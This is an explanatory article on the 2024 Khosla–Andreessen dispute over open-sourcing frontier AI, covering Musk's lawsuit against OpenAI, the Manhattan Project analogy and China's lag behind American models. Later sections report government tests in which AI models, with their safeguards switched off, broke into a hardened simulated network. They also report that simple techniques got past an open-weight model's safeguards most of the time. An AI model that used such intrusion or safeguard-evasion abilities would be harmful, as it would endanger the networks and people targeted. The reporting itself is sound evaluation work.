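# Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen on open-sourcing frontier AI, March 2024

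## What was said in March 2024, and by whom

In early March 2024, the American venture capitalists Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued on the social network X over whether companies should release their most capable AI models for anyone to use and alter. Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and head of Khosla Ventures, was an early investor in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He likened AI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and said the United States was in a contest with China that it had to win. Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), replied that AI is mathematics and that American laboratories could not keep secrets anyway. He also accused Khosla of lobbying for a ban. Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, joined the argument.

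The exchange lasted less than a week, and many of the posts are only a few lines long, but policymakers in Washington were debating the same question. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for more oversight of companies that build AI models. Khosla thought such regulation appropriate, while a16z warned the administration about the order's effects on open-source startups, as Alex Konrad reported in *Inside The Silicon Valley Influence Battle For AI's Future* (Forbes, June 2024).

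### Open, closed and "open source"

The dispute was about frontier models, the most capable models of their time (Khosla called them "state of the art"). Such a model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces by training the model on data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it for other purposes.

The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights and sells or gives access to the model over the internet. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models. When something goes wrong, the developer of a closed model can cut off a customer who misuses it or quickly change the model for everyone. A developer that has published weights cannot take them back from people who have downloaded them.

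"Open source" is an older, stricter term that comes from software. The Peak's *The billionaires are fighting about AI again* explains that it means a program is distributed with its code and that others may modify and build on it. The strict equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and enough information about the data for an outsider to build something similar, under a licence that lets anyone use the result for any purpose. People called Llama open source even though it did not meet that standard, since Meta withheld the training data and required the very largest companies to ask for permission.

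The men who argued in March 2024 used the term just as loosely, to mean published weights, published research, or a general freedom to work on AI. They also conflated the question of whether OpenAI should give away what it has built with the question of whether the law should stop others, such as Meta, from giving away what they have built. A person can consistently answer no to both, and the exchange became heated in good part because the men switched between them.

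### The lawsuit that started it

Musk had founded OpenAI as a nonprofit with Sam Altman and others in 2015, and had given it about $38 million. He left in 2018, according to a Quartz round-up of reactions to the lawsuit. Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, incorrectly gives the year as 2019, possibly because Musk was still a donor then.

On 29 February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in a California court, alleging breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair business practices. He said OpenAI had promised to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit but had in effect become a closed subsidiary of Microsoft, its largest investor. He asked the court to order the company to open its research and technology to the public, which turned a dispute about a nonprofit's promises into one about open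 source.

OpenAI answered on Tuesday 5 March by publishing some of Musk's old emails. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, quote the exchange about openness. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that as the company got closer to building AI it would make sense to "start being less open". He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup."

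That is awkward for Musk because it suggests he knew of the plan to become less open eight years before he sued over it, and agreed to it. But OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and a one-word reply is weak evidence of what he thought he was agreeing to. The emails also have no bearing on whether Sutskever's plan was good, which is what Khosla and Andreessen were arguing about by then.

### The posts, in order

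Accounts differ slightly on how the argument began. Confino starts with a post in which Khosla said he had known Altman since OpenAI's early days and fully supported him, and called the lawsuits "a massive distraction" from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as smart as a human. Newcomer (2024), in *New Partners at Khosla Ventures + Vinod Khosla Scraps on X*, starts with a ruder post from Saturday 2 March. In it, Khosla wrote that Musk's suit felt like "sour grapes" from a man who had not stayed committed and now had a rival company, and added "if you can't innovate, litigate". The investor Jason Calacanis objected that Musk had been a founder, and Musk added that Khosla "doesn't know what he is talking about here".

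Andreessen replied to Khosla's message of support with one sentence: "Vinod is lobbying to ban open source." Khosla's message mentioned neither a ban nor open source.

Khosla answered on 2 March, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He added that AI was more serious for national security than the bomb had been. He said the United States was in a "tech economic war with China", his term for the two countries' contest for technological, economic and political influence, and that patriotism was about winning it, "not slogans".

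On Sunday 3 March, Andreessen discussed the comparison at length. He wrote that if AI really is like atomic technology in 1943, OpenAI should have the security of a wartime weapons laboratory, but it had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". On the same premise, he assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night and concluded that the government must nationalise OpenAI at once. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the post in the newsletter issue *AI #54* and reported that it drew 1.2 million views.

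Andreessen was not seriously calling for nationalisation. In a follow-up the same day he wrote, "Of course every part of this is absurd." AI "isn't nukes, it's math", he said, and he argued that companies of any size, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to pursue it. He also said the state should not take over AI companies, formally or in effect. Readers who see only the first post will think he held the opposite view. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, quotes the call for nationalisation near the top and explains only further down that Andreessen did not want it.

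Musk took the part about security at face value, replying on 3 March that "it would certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP." Khosla partly agreed. He wrote that the government should help frontier AI companies with cyber defence and require them to have it. He opposed slowing the work down because he thought hostile states were a far bigger danger than the technology.

LeCun had joined the argument by Monday 4 March. He wrote that "no one is asking for closed-source AI to be banned", but that some people were lobbying governments around the world to ban or limit open source. He said some of them invoked military and economic security, and others "the fantasy of existential risk". He names nobody in the passage Confino quotes, but his description of those who invoke security fits Khosla and echoes Andreessen's charge.

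The same day, the discussion turned to the values AI systems follow, and Khosla wondered which groups would decide them. Andreessen suggested adding "crazed activist lunatics" at a handful of giant West Coast technology companies to the list. Confino counts this as common ground, but it is narrow, because people can share a worry about who has the power to set a model's values and still disagree about whether publishing the weights is the remedy.

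On Wednesday 6 March, the day after OpenAI published the emails, Khosla criticised Musk again in a numbered series of posts. He wrote that the suit was salve for "a bruised ego because no one wanted him running" OpenAI, and he used against Musk a line Musk had once used on Jeff Bezos, that you cannot "sue your way to the moon". *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduces the third post. The same day, the Justice Department announced that a former Google engineer had been charged with stealing AI trade secrets. Andreessen then put the news next to his own lines about nightly downloads, as if it confirmed them.

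### How the lawsuit ended

Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, a day before a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court that August. By the eve of the trial he had dropped 24 of his 26 claims, including fraud, leaving unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Musk's demands as more than $130 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the company's conversion to a for-profit. The list does not include an order to publish research, the demand that had drawn Andreessen to his side.

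Musk had better evidence on the for-profit question than on openness. In November 2017, Altman and Brockman assured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman afterwards wrote in his private notes that Musk would be able to say, correctly, that "we weren't honest with him in the end" about wanting a for-profit without him.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended after two years without a ruling on whether the company had broken a promise or ought to be open. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year time limit for suing, as reported in Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury concluded that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon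 Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit expired was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

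### Who stood to gain

All four men had money or a job riding on the question.

Khosla has the clearest financial interest. His firm invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, when investors valued the company at $1 billion. He told Fortune in 2026 that this was twice the size of any first investment he had made in 40 years, and that he had sent his investors a letter of apology with it. Konrad estimated in June 2024 that the stake could eventually be worth 100 times as much, or $5 billion. OpenAI makes its money by selling access to closed models, so a free model of the same quality would hurt its business.

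Khosla says he was thinking about China before he was thinking about the money. The Chinese company Baidu had opened a site near Google's headquarters and was hiring engineers there, and he thought the West needed a second serious AI effort. He gave this account seven years after his 2019 investment, so it is weak evidence of his motives at the time. But he held the view before Musk sued. In December 2023, he told a Fortune conference that the AI race would decide whether America or China held political influence over the world.

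Reilly (2024), in *Apocalypse Not*, a newsletter from the news site The Markup, pointed out that the more dangerous a company's technology sounds, the more attention and investment it attracts. By that reasoning, Khosla's comparison of OpenAI's products to the atomic bomb is also good advertising.

Andreessen had financial interests on both sides. He sat on the board of Meta, which was giving Llama away, as Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) had noted. In December 2023 his firm, a16z, led an investment of more than $400 million in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. The firm also employed 27 lawyers and policy specialists, and some of their work was opposing rules that would burden companies like Mistral, so Khosla was not the only one with a lobbying interest. But a16z had also reportedly bought shares in OpenAI in 2023. Reilly states without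 qualification that both men were OpenAI investors, while Konrad says "reportedly", and a16z declined to comment to Forbes. If the report is right, Andreessen was attacking a company he partly owned, which would count a little in favour of his sincerity, but we can't say how much without knowing the size of the holding.

LeCun was a paid employee of Meta, which makes its money from advertising and does not depend on selling access to models. Meta can therefore afford to give its models away, and every good free model makes it harder for OpenAI or Google to charge for theirs.

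Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. A court order forcing OpenAI to publish its research would have given xAI, among others, access to it, and OpenAI's lawyers said in March 2024 that this was the purpose of Musk's suit. His chatbot, Grok, was closed when he filed the suit. According to The Peak, he did not promise to open-source it until OpenAI had published his emails. xAI then released the weights of the first version. His record on the wider issue is mixed, since in March 2023 he had called for a six-month pause in AI development on safety grounds.

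Andreessen's side emphasized motives like these. Martin Casado, a colleague of his at a16z, told Forbes that a company in the lead will always say that AI is dangerous and needs regulating, "so keep it closed". He called this regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to keep competitors out. Regulatory capture does happen, which is a good reason to examine Khosla's premises closely, but it does not make them false. How far Chinese developers lag behind American ones depends on chips, engineers and what they can copy, not on Khosla's investments. The same argument about motives applies equally to Meta and its directors. A speaker's interests should count most when he offers only his word, as with the nightly Chinese downloads, which Andreessen himself called "my own assumption".

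## Khosla's comparison with the Manhattan Project

Khosla answered Andreessen with a question about the atomic bomb, which is not yet an argument about AI. His essays, interviews and a talk at Stanford supply the argument behind it:

1. Frontier AI will decide which countries hold economic and political power.
2. The United States is in a contest with China that it must win.
3. Openly releasing a frontier model gives China what the model can do.
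4. A country should not give an adversary so decisive a capability.

So American companies should not openly release frontier models.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has a strong reason to accept the conclusion, unless open release brings benefits large enough to outweigh China's gain. But the conclusion is about what companies should do. Justifying a law to stop them also requires showing that officials could draw the line in the right place and enforce it without imposing too great a burden. Khosla rarely separates the case for such a law from the case about what companies should do. Whether the premise about China's gain is true depends on what Chinese developers can build or copy without American help. The other three premises have to be judged separately.

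### Power, values and China

In *What is at stake in this AI based techno-economic war*, Khosla argues that AI multiplies what workers and experts can do, so the country that leads in it will grow faster. He imagines that country also sharing the benefits abroad by exporting AI doctors, educators and entertainers almost free. He thinks these exports would bring it influence, which would in turn spread its values.

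He expects that within twenty years AI could perform "up to 80% of 80%" of economically valuable human functions, or up to 64%. APARC's *Vinod Khosla Shares Insights Into Future of Sino-American Tech Competition*, an account of his Stanford talk, puts the figure at 80%. Both numbers are guesses. His argument would hold even if the figure were much lower, since a technology that did a quarter of the world's work would still be enormously valuable. But a country would have less reason to withhold AI if it turned out to be less decisive.

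The argument that AI exports bring influence also weakens Khosla's case against open-sourcing, because if influence goes to the country whose AI the world uses, giving good models away is one way to gain it. A hospital in Kenya that builds on an American open-weight model relies on American technology, and without that model it might build on a Chinese one. According to Konrad, Khosla answered that plenty of open-source AI tools would remain available and that foreigners could license the rest. That would work only if the paid models and the second-best free ones could compete with whatever China gives away.

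The United States and China are clearly rivals. Khosla cites China's 14th five-year plan, which he reads as declaring an intention to win in AI and 5G, and at Stanford he called the contest a "war for political philosophy". The claim that the United States "must win" is stronger, because it rests on the assumptions that the leader's advantage will last and that other countries will have to live under the influence of one side or the other. Khosla offers little argument for these assumptions, and one of his own investments is some evidence against the second. He backed Sarvam AI, an Indian company whose chief executive told Forbes that the aim was to avoid depending on either China or the United States.

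Khosla rejects the main alternative to a race, an international treaty, because he thinks nobody could verify it. He argues that the world can see when someone uses a nuclear or biological weapon, but that the use of AI is easy to hide. This misdescribes arms control, which mostly checks what states build and store. The treaty on biological weapons has no inspection system. The sites that train the largest models are also hard to conceal. Albergotti (2024), in *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI’s climate impact*, asked Khosla about data centres that would each draw five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Inspectors could check a limit on such sites more easily than a limit on how people use AI. China might still refuse such a limit or break it, and Khosla's distrust of its government may be enough to support his case against a treaty.

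Khosla's comparison doesn't depend on AI escaping human control. In the essay on the techno-economic war, he says the danger of a sentient AI destroying humanity is probably smaller than that of an asteroid strike, and much smaller than the danger from China. According to Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI*, he told a conference that talk of existential risk was "nonsensical". In *AI*, a longer essay from September 2024, he takes the risk more seriously, calling a malevolent, independent AI "probably the most significant threat AI poses". But he also says there that falling behind is by far the largest danger, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. In both essays he advises spending more on safety research and not slowing down.

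This separates him from others who wanted to restrict open models. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and another early backer of OpenAI, told Forbes that someone could train a freely available model to produce a bioweapon, and that nobody could take the model back. Hoffman's worry applies to a powerful open model from any country, whereas Khosla's argument applies only while American models are better than Chinese ones, because it is about protecting that lead.

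### Where the comparison holds

The Manhattan Project was both secret and a crash programme, and Khosla wants the same combination for AI, so the comparison is apt on this point. He has called technological leadership "worthy of wartime mobilization", and he opposes both slowing the work and giving away the results.

The comparison fits worse on ownership and purpose. The US government owned the bomb, which was only a weapon, so keeping it secret did not deprive any hospital or small business of a useful tool. Private firms own frontier models and sell access to them around the world for writing, programming, research and much else. Closing the models disadvantages some of those users, who have to pay the developer's price and cannot freely alter the models.

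Khosla told Forbes, "A bomb affects one area. AI will affect all areas simultaneously." He meant that AI is more serious than the bomb. But a technology that affects everything also has far more legitimate users, so his remark implies that restricting AI would do more harm, as would losing it.

Khosla has also expressed doubts about the analogy. In the September 2024 essay he wrote that comparing AI to nuclear weapons as an existential risk was "somewhat misplaced", because nuclear weapons have an immediate and clear destructive potential, whereas AI is a tool that people can design and guide. He was answering people who fear extinction, while his question to Andreessen was about who should have the technology, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other. But the difference he described concerns AI itself, so it weakens his own comparison too. He made the comparison again three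 months later.

The analogy is most useful when applied to the physical bottleneck. More than 90% of the Manhattan Project's nearly $2 billion cost went to building factories and producing fissile material (uranium and plutonium). Even a physicist who fully understood the bomb in 1945 could not have made one without such factories.

AI has its own bottleneck in advanced chips and the power to run them, but much of the expense is in training, which may take a developer months and a great deal of money. Once the weights exist, anyone with the file can copy it for almost nothing and run it on far less hardware than training took. Releasing weights is therefore more like handing over a finished bomb than publishing the physics behind it. This is the best point in Khosla's favour, though his posts did not spell it out.

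Releasing a model's weights gives away more than handing over a bomb in one respect, because a bomb explodes once, while any number of people can use and retrain a model. It gives away less in other respects, because the weights don't show how to train a better model and they go out of date. A bomb from 1945 could still have destroyed a city ten years later, but The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier in hacking ability. A rival mostly gains time from an open release, which matters much more if the contest is a race with a finishing line, as Khosla believes.

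### What the United States published in 1945

In an interview with Joaquin (2024), in *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*, Khosla said of open-sourcing the Manhattan Project, "Nobody thinks about doing that." But the American government did publish part of it on 12 August 1945, six days after bombing Hiroshima, in an official account by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, known as the Smyth Report. In a recollection on the International Atomic Energy Agency's website, Smyth says that President Truman made the final decision to release it.

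Smyth (1945) gave a democratic reason for publishing the *Smyth Report*: citizens are responsible for their country's policy and can only act wisely if they are informed. He wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain the bomb to everyone else. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in the foreword that the book contained all the scientific information the public could have for the time being. He warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

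Groves also had a practical motive. Wellerstein (2017) explains in *The Smyth Report* that about 500,000 people had worked on the project and that Groves feared a thousand small leaks if they did not know what they could talk about. The report showed them what they could discuss, and it could include only information that was already known, fairly obvious, or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs".

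A letter that Smyth wrote in April 1945, quoted at length in Wellerstein (2012), *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, shows how this worked in practice. The nuclear physics could stay, but the approaches to designing the weapon, the metallurgy and a good deal of the chemistry had to go. The published report doesn't mention implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb to squeeze plutonium with explosives. It has two paragraphs on Hanford, the plutonium production site, which took up a fifth of the project's resources. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the physics relatively simple and says the real challenge lay in the subjects that Smyth largely left out.

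Some officials argued that even this report would give the Soviet Union too much help, and the British agreed to its release only under pressure. The Soviets quickly translated it into Russian. Critics at the time said that an outline of the whole effort was exactly what a rival needed, because anyone who started on the right path would work out the details. That objection is fair, although Soviet spies had already obtained some of what the report omitted.

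So the United States disclosed only part of the Manhattan Project. It published the basic science and the project's history but withheld the engineering, the material and the weapon. AI developers can also choose how much to disclose. They can describe a model in general terms, publish the full training method, sell access, or release the weights. In his question, Khosla treats all of these options as a single choice.

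The precedent supports Khosla's position on the weights, since nobody in 1945 proposed to hand out bombs. It gives less support to his wider view that American researchers should keep their work from China. "I'd prefer it if they published their research and we didn't," he told Joaquin. Even Groves, who favoured secrecy, found some science safe to publish. It was safe, however, because a reader of the Smyth Report still needed a factory. A rival who reads an AI paper may already have the data centre, and the paper could then be more useful to them than the published physics was in 1945.

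### "It's math"

Andreessen's shortest objection to the comparison was that AI "isn't nukes, it's math". This is a fair description of a model, which produces its answers by doing arithmetic on its weights, but it doesn't settle what the model can do. Similarly, a virus's genome is a sequence written in four letters, but publishing the sequence of a deadly virus is still dangerous.

The slogan suggests a better argument, that secrecy will fail if AI is like mathematics. Mathematicians in different countries discover the same theorems, and no government can keep a theorem from people who can prove it. This argument is reasonable for the methods of AI research, but it applies poorly to a model's weights, because nobody can rediscover a particular set of weights by reasoning alone. They come from a very expensive computation, and a rival without the file has to pay for its own.

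In another post that March, which Konrad quotes, Andreessen wrote that either AI is a terrifying threat and the state must nationalise and militarise the laboratories at once, or it is "just software and math" and the lobbying should stop. Most technologies with military uses fit neither description. For example, private companies make advanced chips and sell them for many purposes, but governments restrict who may buy the best ones. Khosla calls for strong export controls in his essay, so his position is close to this middle one.

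A recent test gives some idea of what the mathematics can do. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes having AI models try to break into the simulated network of a company that did sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, this one had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and they had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems without being told how.

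Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The successful models built and repaired their own tools and ran experiments to find weaknesses, which the institute had not seen on its earlier networks.

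*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching it or responding to the intrusion. The testers had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

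The institute also turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use. But this is the right condition to test in a dispute about open release, because someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

Intelligence services routinely steal secrets from research networks, so a tool that does it unaided for $168 clearly has military value. It is hard to say how much, because there were no defenders. The result is good evidence against the view that "it's math" ends the discussion, but it falls far short of showing that AI will decide which country leads the world.

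### Did Khosla want a ban?

Andreessen opened the argument by saying that Khosla was lobbying to ban open source, and Khosla's reply about the Manhattan Project neither confirmed nor denied this. LeCun made the same complaint in general terms. He was right that most of the lobbying was against open-source AI, although Musk had just asked a court to make OpenAI open up its technology. People who worry about dangerous models will naturally propose restrictions on open releases, which cannot be undone, so the imbalance does not show that the lobbyists were acting in bad faith.

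Confino concluded at the time that neither camp wanted to ban the other's approach entirely. Khosla's later statements support this, but they also show that he wanted a partial ban. In October 2024 he told Albergotti that he was on record against openly releasing the most advanced models, "but only" those. He applied this to the Middle East as well as China. In the December interview, Joaquin asked him about a June 2024 essay that urged the government to treat AI as a military secret. Khosla replied that long before such discussions he "was lobbying to ban open-sourcing state-of-the-art AI models". He said he had spent two years talking to politicians of both parties and had also spoken to a national security advisor and the CIA.

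Andreessen was therefore right about the lobbying and right to call its aim a ban. Khosla gives no dates for particular meetings, but two years of them would include March 2024. Andreessen didn't mention that the ban would cover only frontier models. Khosla wanted to leave alone the vast amount of ordinary open-source software, as well as open AI models that are small or a generation old. He said his position on frontier models was unusual for him because he supports open source in general.

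He also seemed willing to accept less than a ban. He told Joaquin he was encouraged that OpenAI had delayed its latest model by a month or two so that national security officials could vet it. He said more companies seemed to be doing the same, "although not Meta", and that this might let open-source AI coexist with national security.

The limit matters, but it would have done little to reassure Meta or Mistral, because under a rule against releasing the best models, an American open-weight model could never be the best, however good its developer was. Khosla did not name a threshold in these interviews or say who would set one, and a threshold for the "state of the art" has to move whenever the models improve. His proposal would need officials who could keep up with AI and change policy that often, but in the same conversation with Albergotti, he said that governments cannot hire people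 able to keep up and cannot change their policies every six or twelve months.

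## Whether withholding American models keeps China behind

Withholding the best American models would slow China down only if Chinese developers needed them. Khosla thought they did. In a Bloomberg interview about Musk's lawsuit, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China*, he argued that China was benefiting a lot from state-of-the-art open source, as were other hostile states such as Russia and North Korea. He expected rivals without American weights to always be catching up, and he did not accept that it was already too late to withhold the technology.

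Chinese researchers used Meta's Llama models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including members of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama. They retrained the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. They said ChatBIT did better than some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not say how they had measured this or whether anyone was using ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce that on people who already had the weights.

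So Khosla was right that open releases reach the Chinese military, but ChatBIT was far from the frontier. It was built on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and even the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion was well behind the closed models of its day. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged the results of four tests, scaled so that the best result of each era counted as 100. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 39.9, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Under Khosla's rule, Meta could probably still have published the model behind ChatBIT, because he objected only to releasing the state of the art.

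Two later Chinese models are harder to reconcile with his view. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A study in *Open-weight models*, a collection from the research group Epoch AI, describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI had not released o1's weights, so DeepSeek cannot have built R1 by downloading them. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which topped coding leaderboards within 24 hours, according to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"* (Constantin, 2026).

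### How far behind China is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high on an index designed for comparing models over time. By this count, R1 was 130 days behind when DeepSeek published it, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

Moonshot released the weights of an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026, when it was 64 days behind. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, but it was then 93 days behind, or about three months, because a gap measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. American developers had done much better in July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release.

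Most other estimates are somewhat larger than the four months that The Decoder reported. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have also been four months behind on average since January 2026. On hacking, however, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by AISI, the UK institute that tested GPT-6.2 Astra, put two other Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

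The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles new work. A three-month estimate may therefore understate how far behind the Chinese models are.

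All these estimates also leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This is true of both Chinese and American laboratories, so the real gap could be wider or narrower than the gap between their public models.

### What a release would give away

The size of the gap limits how much China can gain from a release. If Chinese developers are three months behind when an American company publishes its best model, they gain at most about three months of progress, because they would have reached that level within three months anyway. By Barry's figures, the limit for hacking would be six or seven months. Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December probably gave China very little, because Kimi K3.1 Pro already had a higher score.

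This limit is rough and applies to a single release. If American companies published every new model as soon as they finished it, China would never be behind for long. A better model might also help Chinese researchers build the next one sooner, in which case they could gain more than the original three months.

A lead of a few months can be valuable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. A gap of that size means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

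Anthropic has shown one way to use such a lead. In the spring of 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But by September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Z.AI's open-weight model had strong abilities of the same kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

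Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in making open ones look dangerous. Their account is still a problem for Khosla's argument, because Anthropic went further than he asked and kept the general public from using the model at all, and its head start lasted about five months.

### Copying a model without its weights

The gap is a flawed test of Khosla's premise because it may itself depend on what American companies have withheld. His supporters can say that China is three months behind, rather than level, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private. His critics can say that China is only three months behind even though those weights are private, so withholding them achieves little. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how Chinese developers keep up.

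One of their methods is distillation, in which a developer sends a better model a huge number of questions, records the answers (and the reasoning, where it can get it), and trains its own model to answer the same way. This requires access to the better model but not to its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic sell that access to millions of people, so withholding the weights does not prevent distillation.

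Neither company offers its main models in mainland China, but Chinese developers have found ways around that. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies used resellers and proxy services that hid their identities and locations. The agencies said that DeepSeek used the results to train R1, and that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

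China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times, that the ministry said developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that these companies evaded restrictions to use it on a huge scale. The agencies give a total number of tokens, but we can't tell from that how good R1 or Kimi K3 would have been without those tokens.

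Better evidence comes from what happened after Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say the newest American models mark their text with a statistical fingerprint and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts, according to Parekh's *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), which draws on press reports. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

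In October, according to Parekh, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models would grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if distillation became impossible. By that estimate, distillation narrows the gap by about 3–6 months.

This evidence is thin, because the estimate is an internal guess reported second-hand and large models are delayed for many reasons. In the meantime, Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. But the people who made the guess know better than most outsiders how much they rely on American models, and their guess is consistent with what happened to GLM-5.5.

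If they are right, Khosla's argument was weak while distillation was easy and gets stronger as distillation gets harder. With a nine-month gap, an American company that published its best model would give Chinese developers up to nine months of progress. It would also defeat the safeguards, because a developer with its own copy of the weights can distil from the model without limits or monitoring. Keeping the weights closed and policing access therefore work much better together than either does alone.

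### Chips

Chinese developers also need computing power, and they have far less of it than American developers. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They concluded that the site had computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

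Horinger has roughly 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate for Horinger has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, but even the top of that range would be only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

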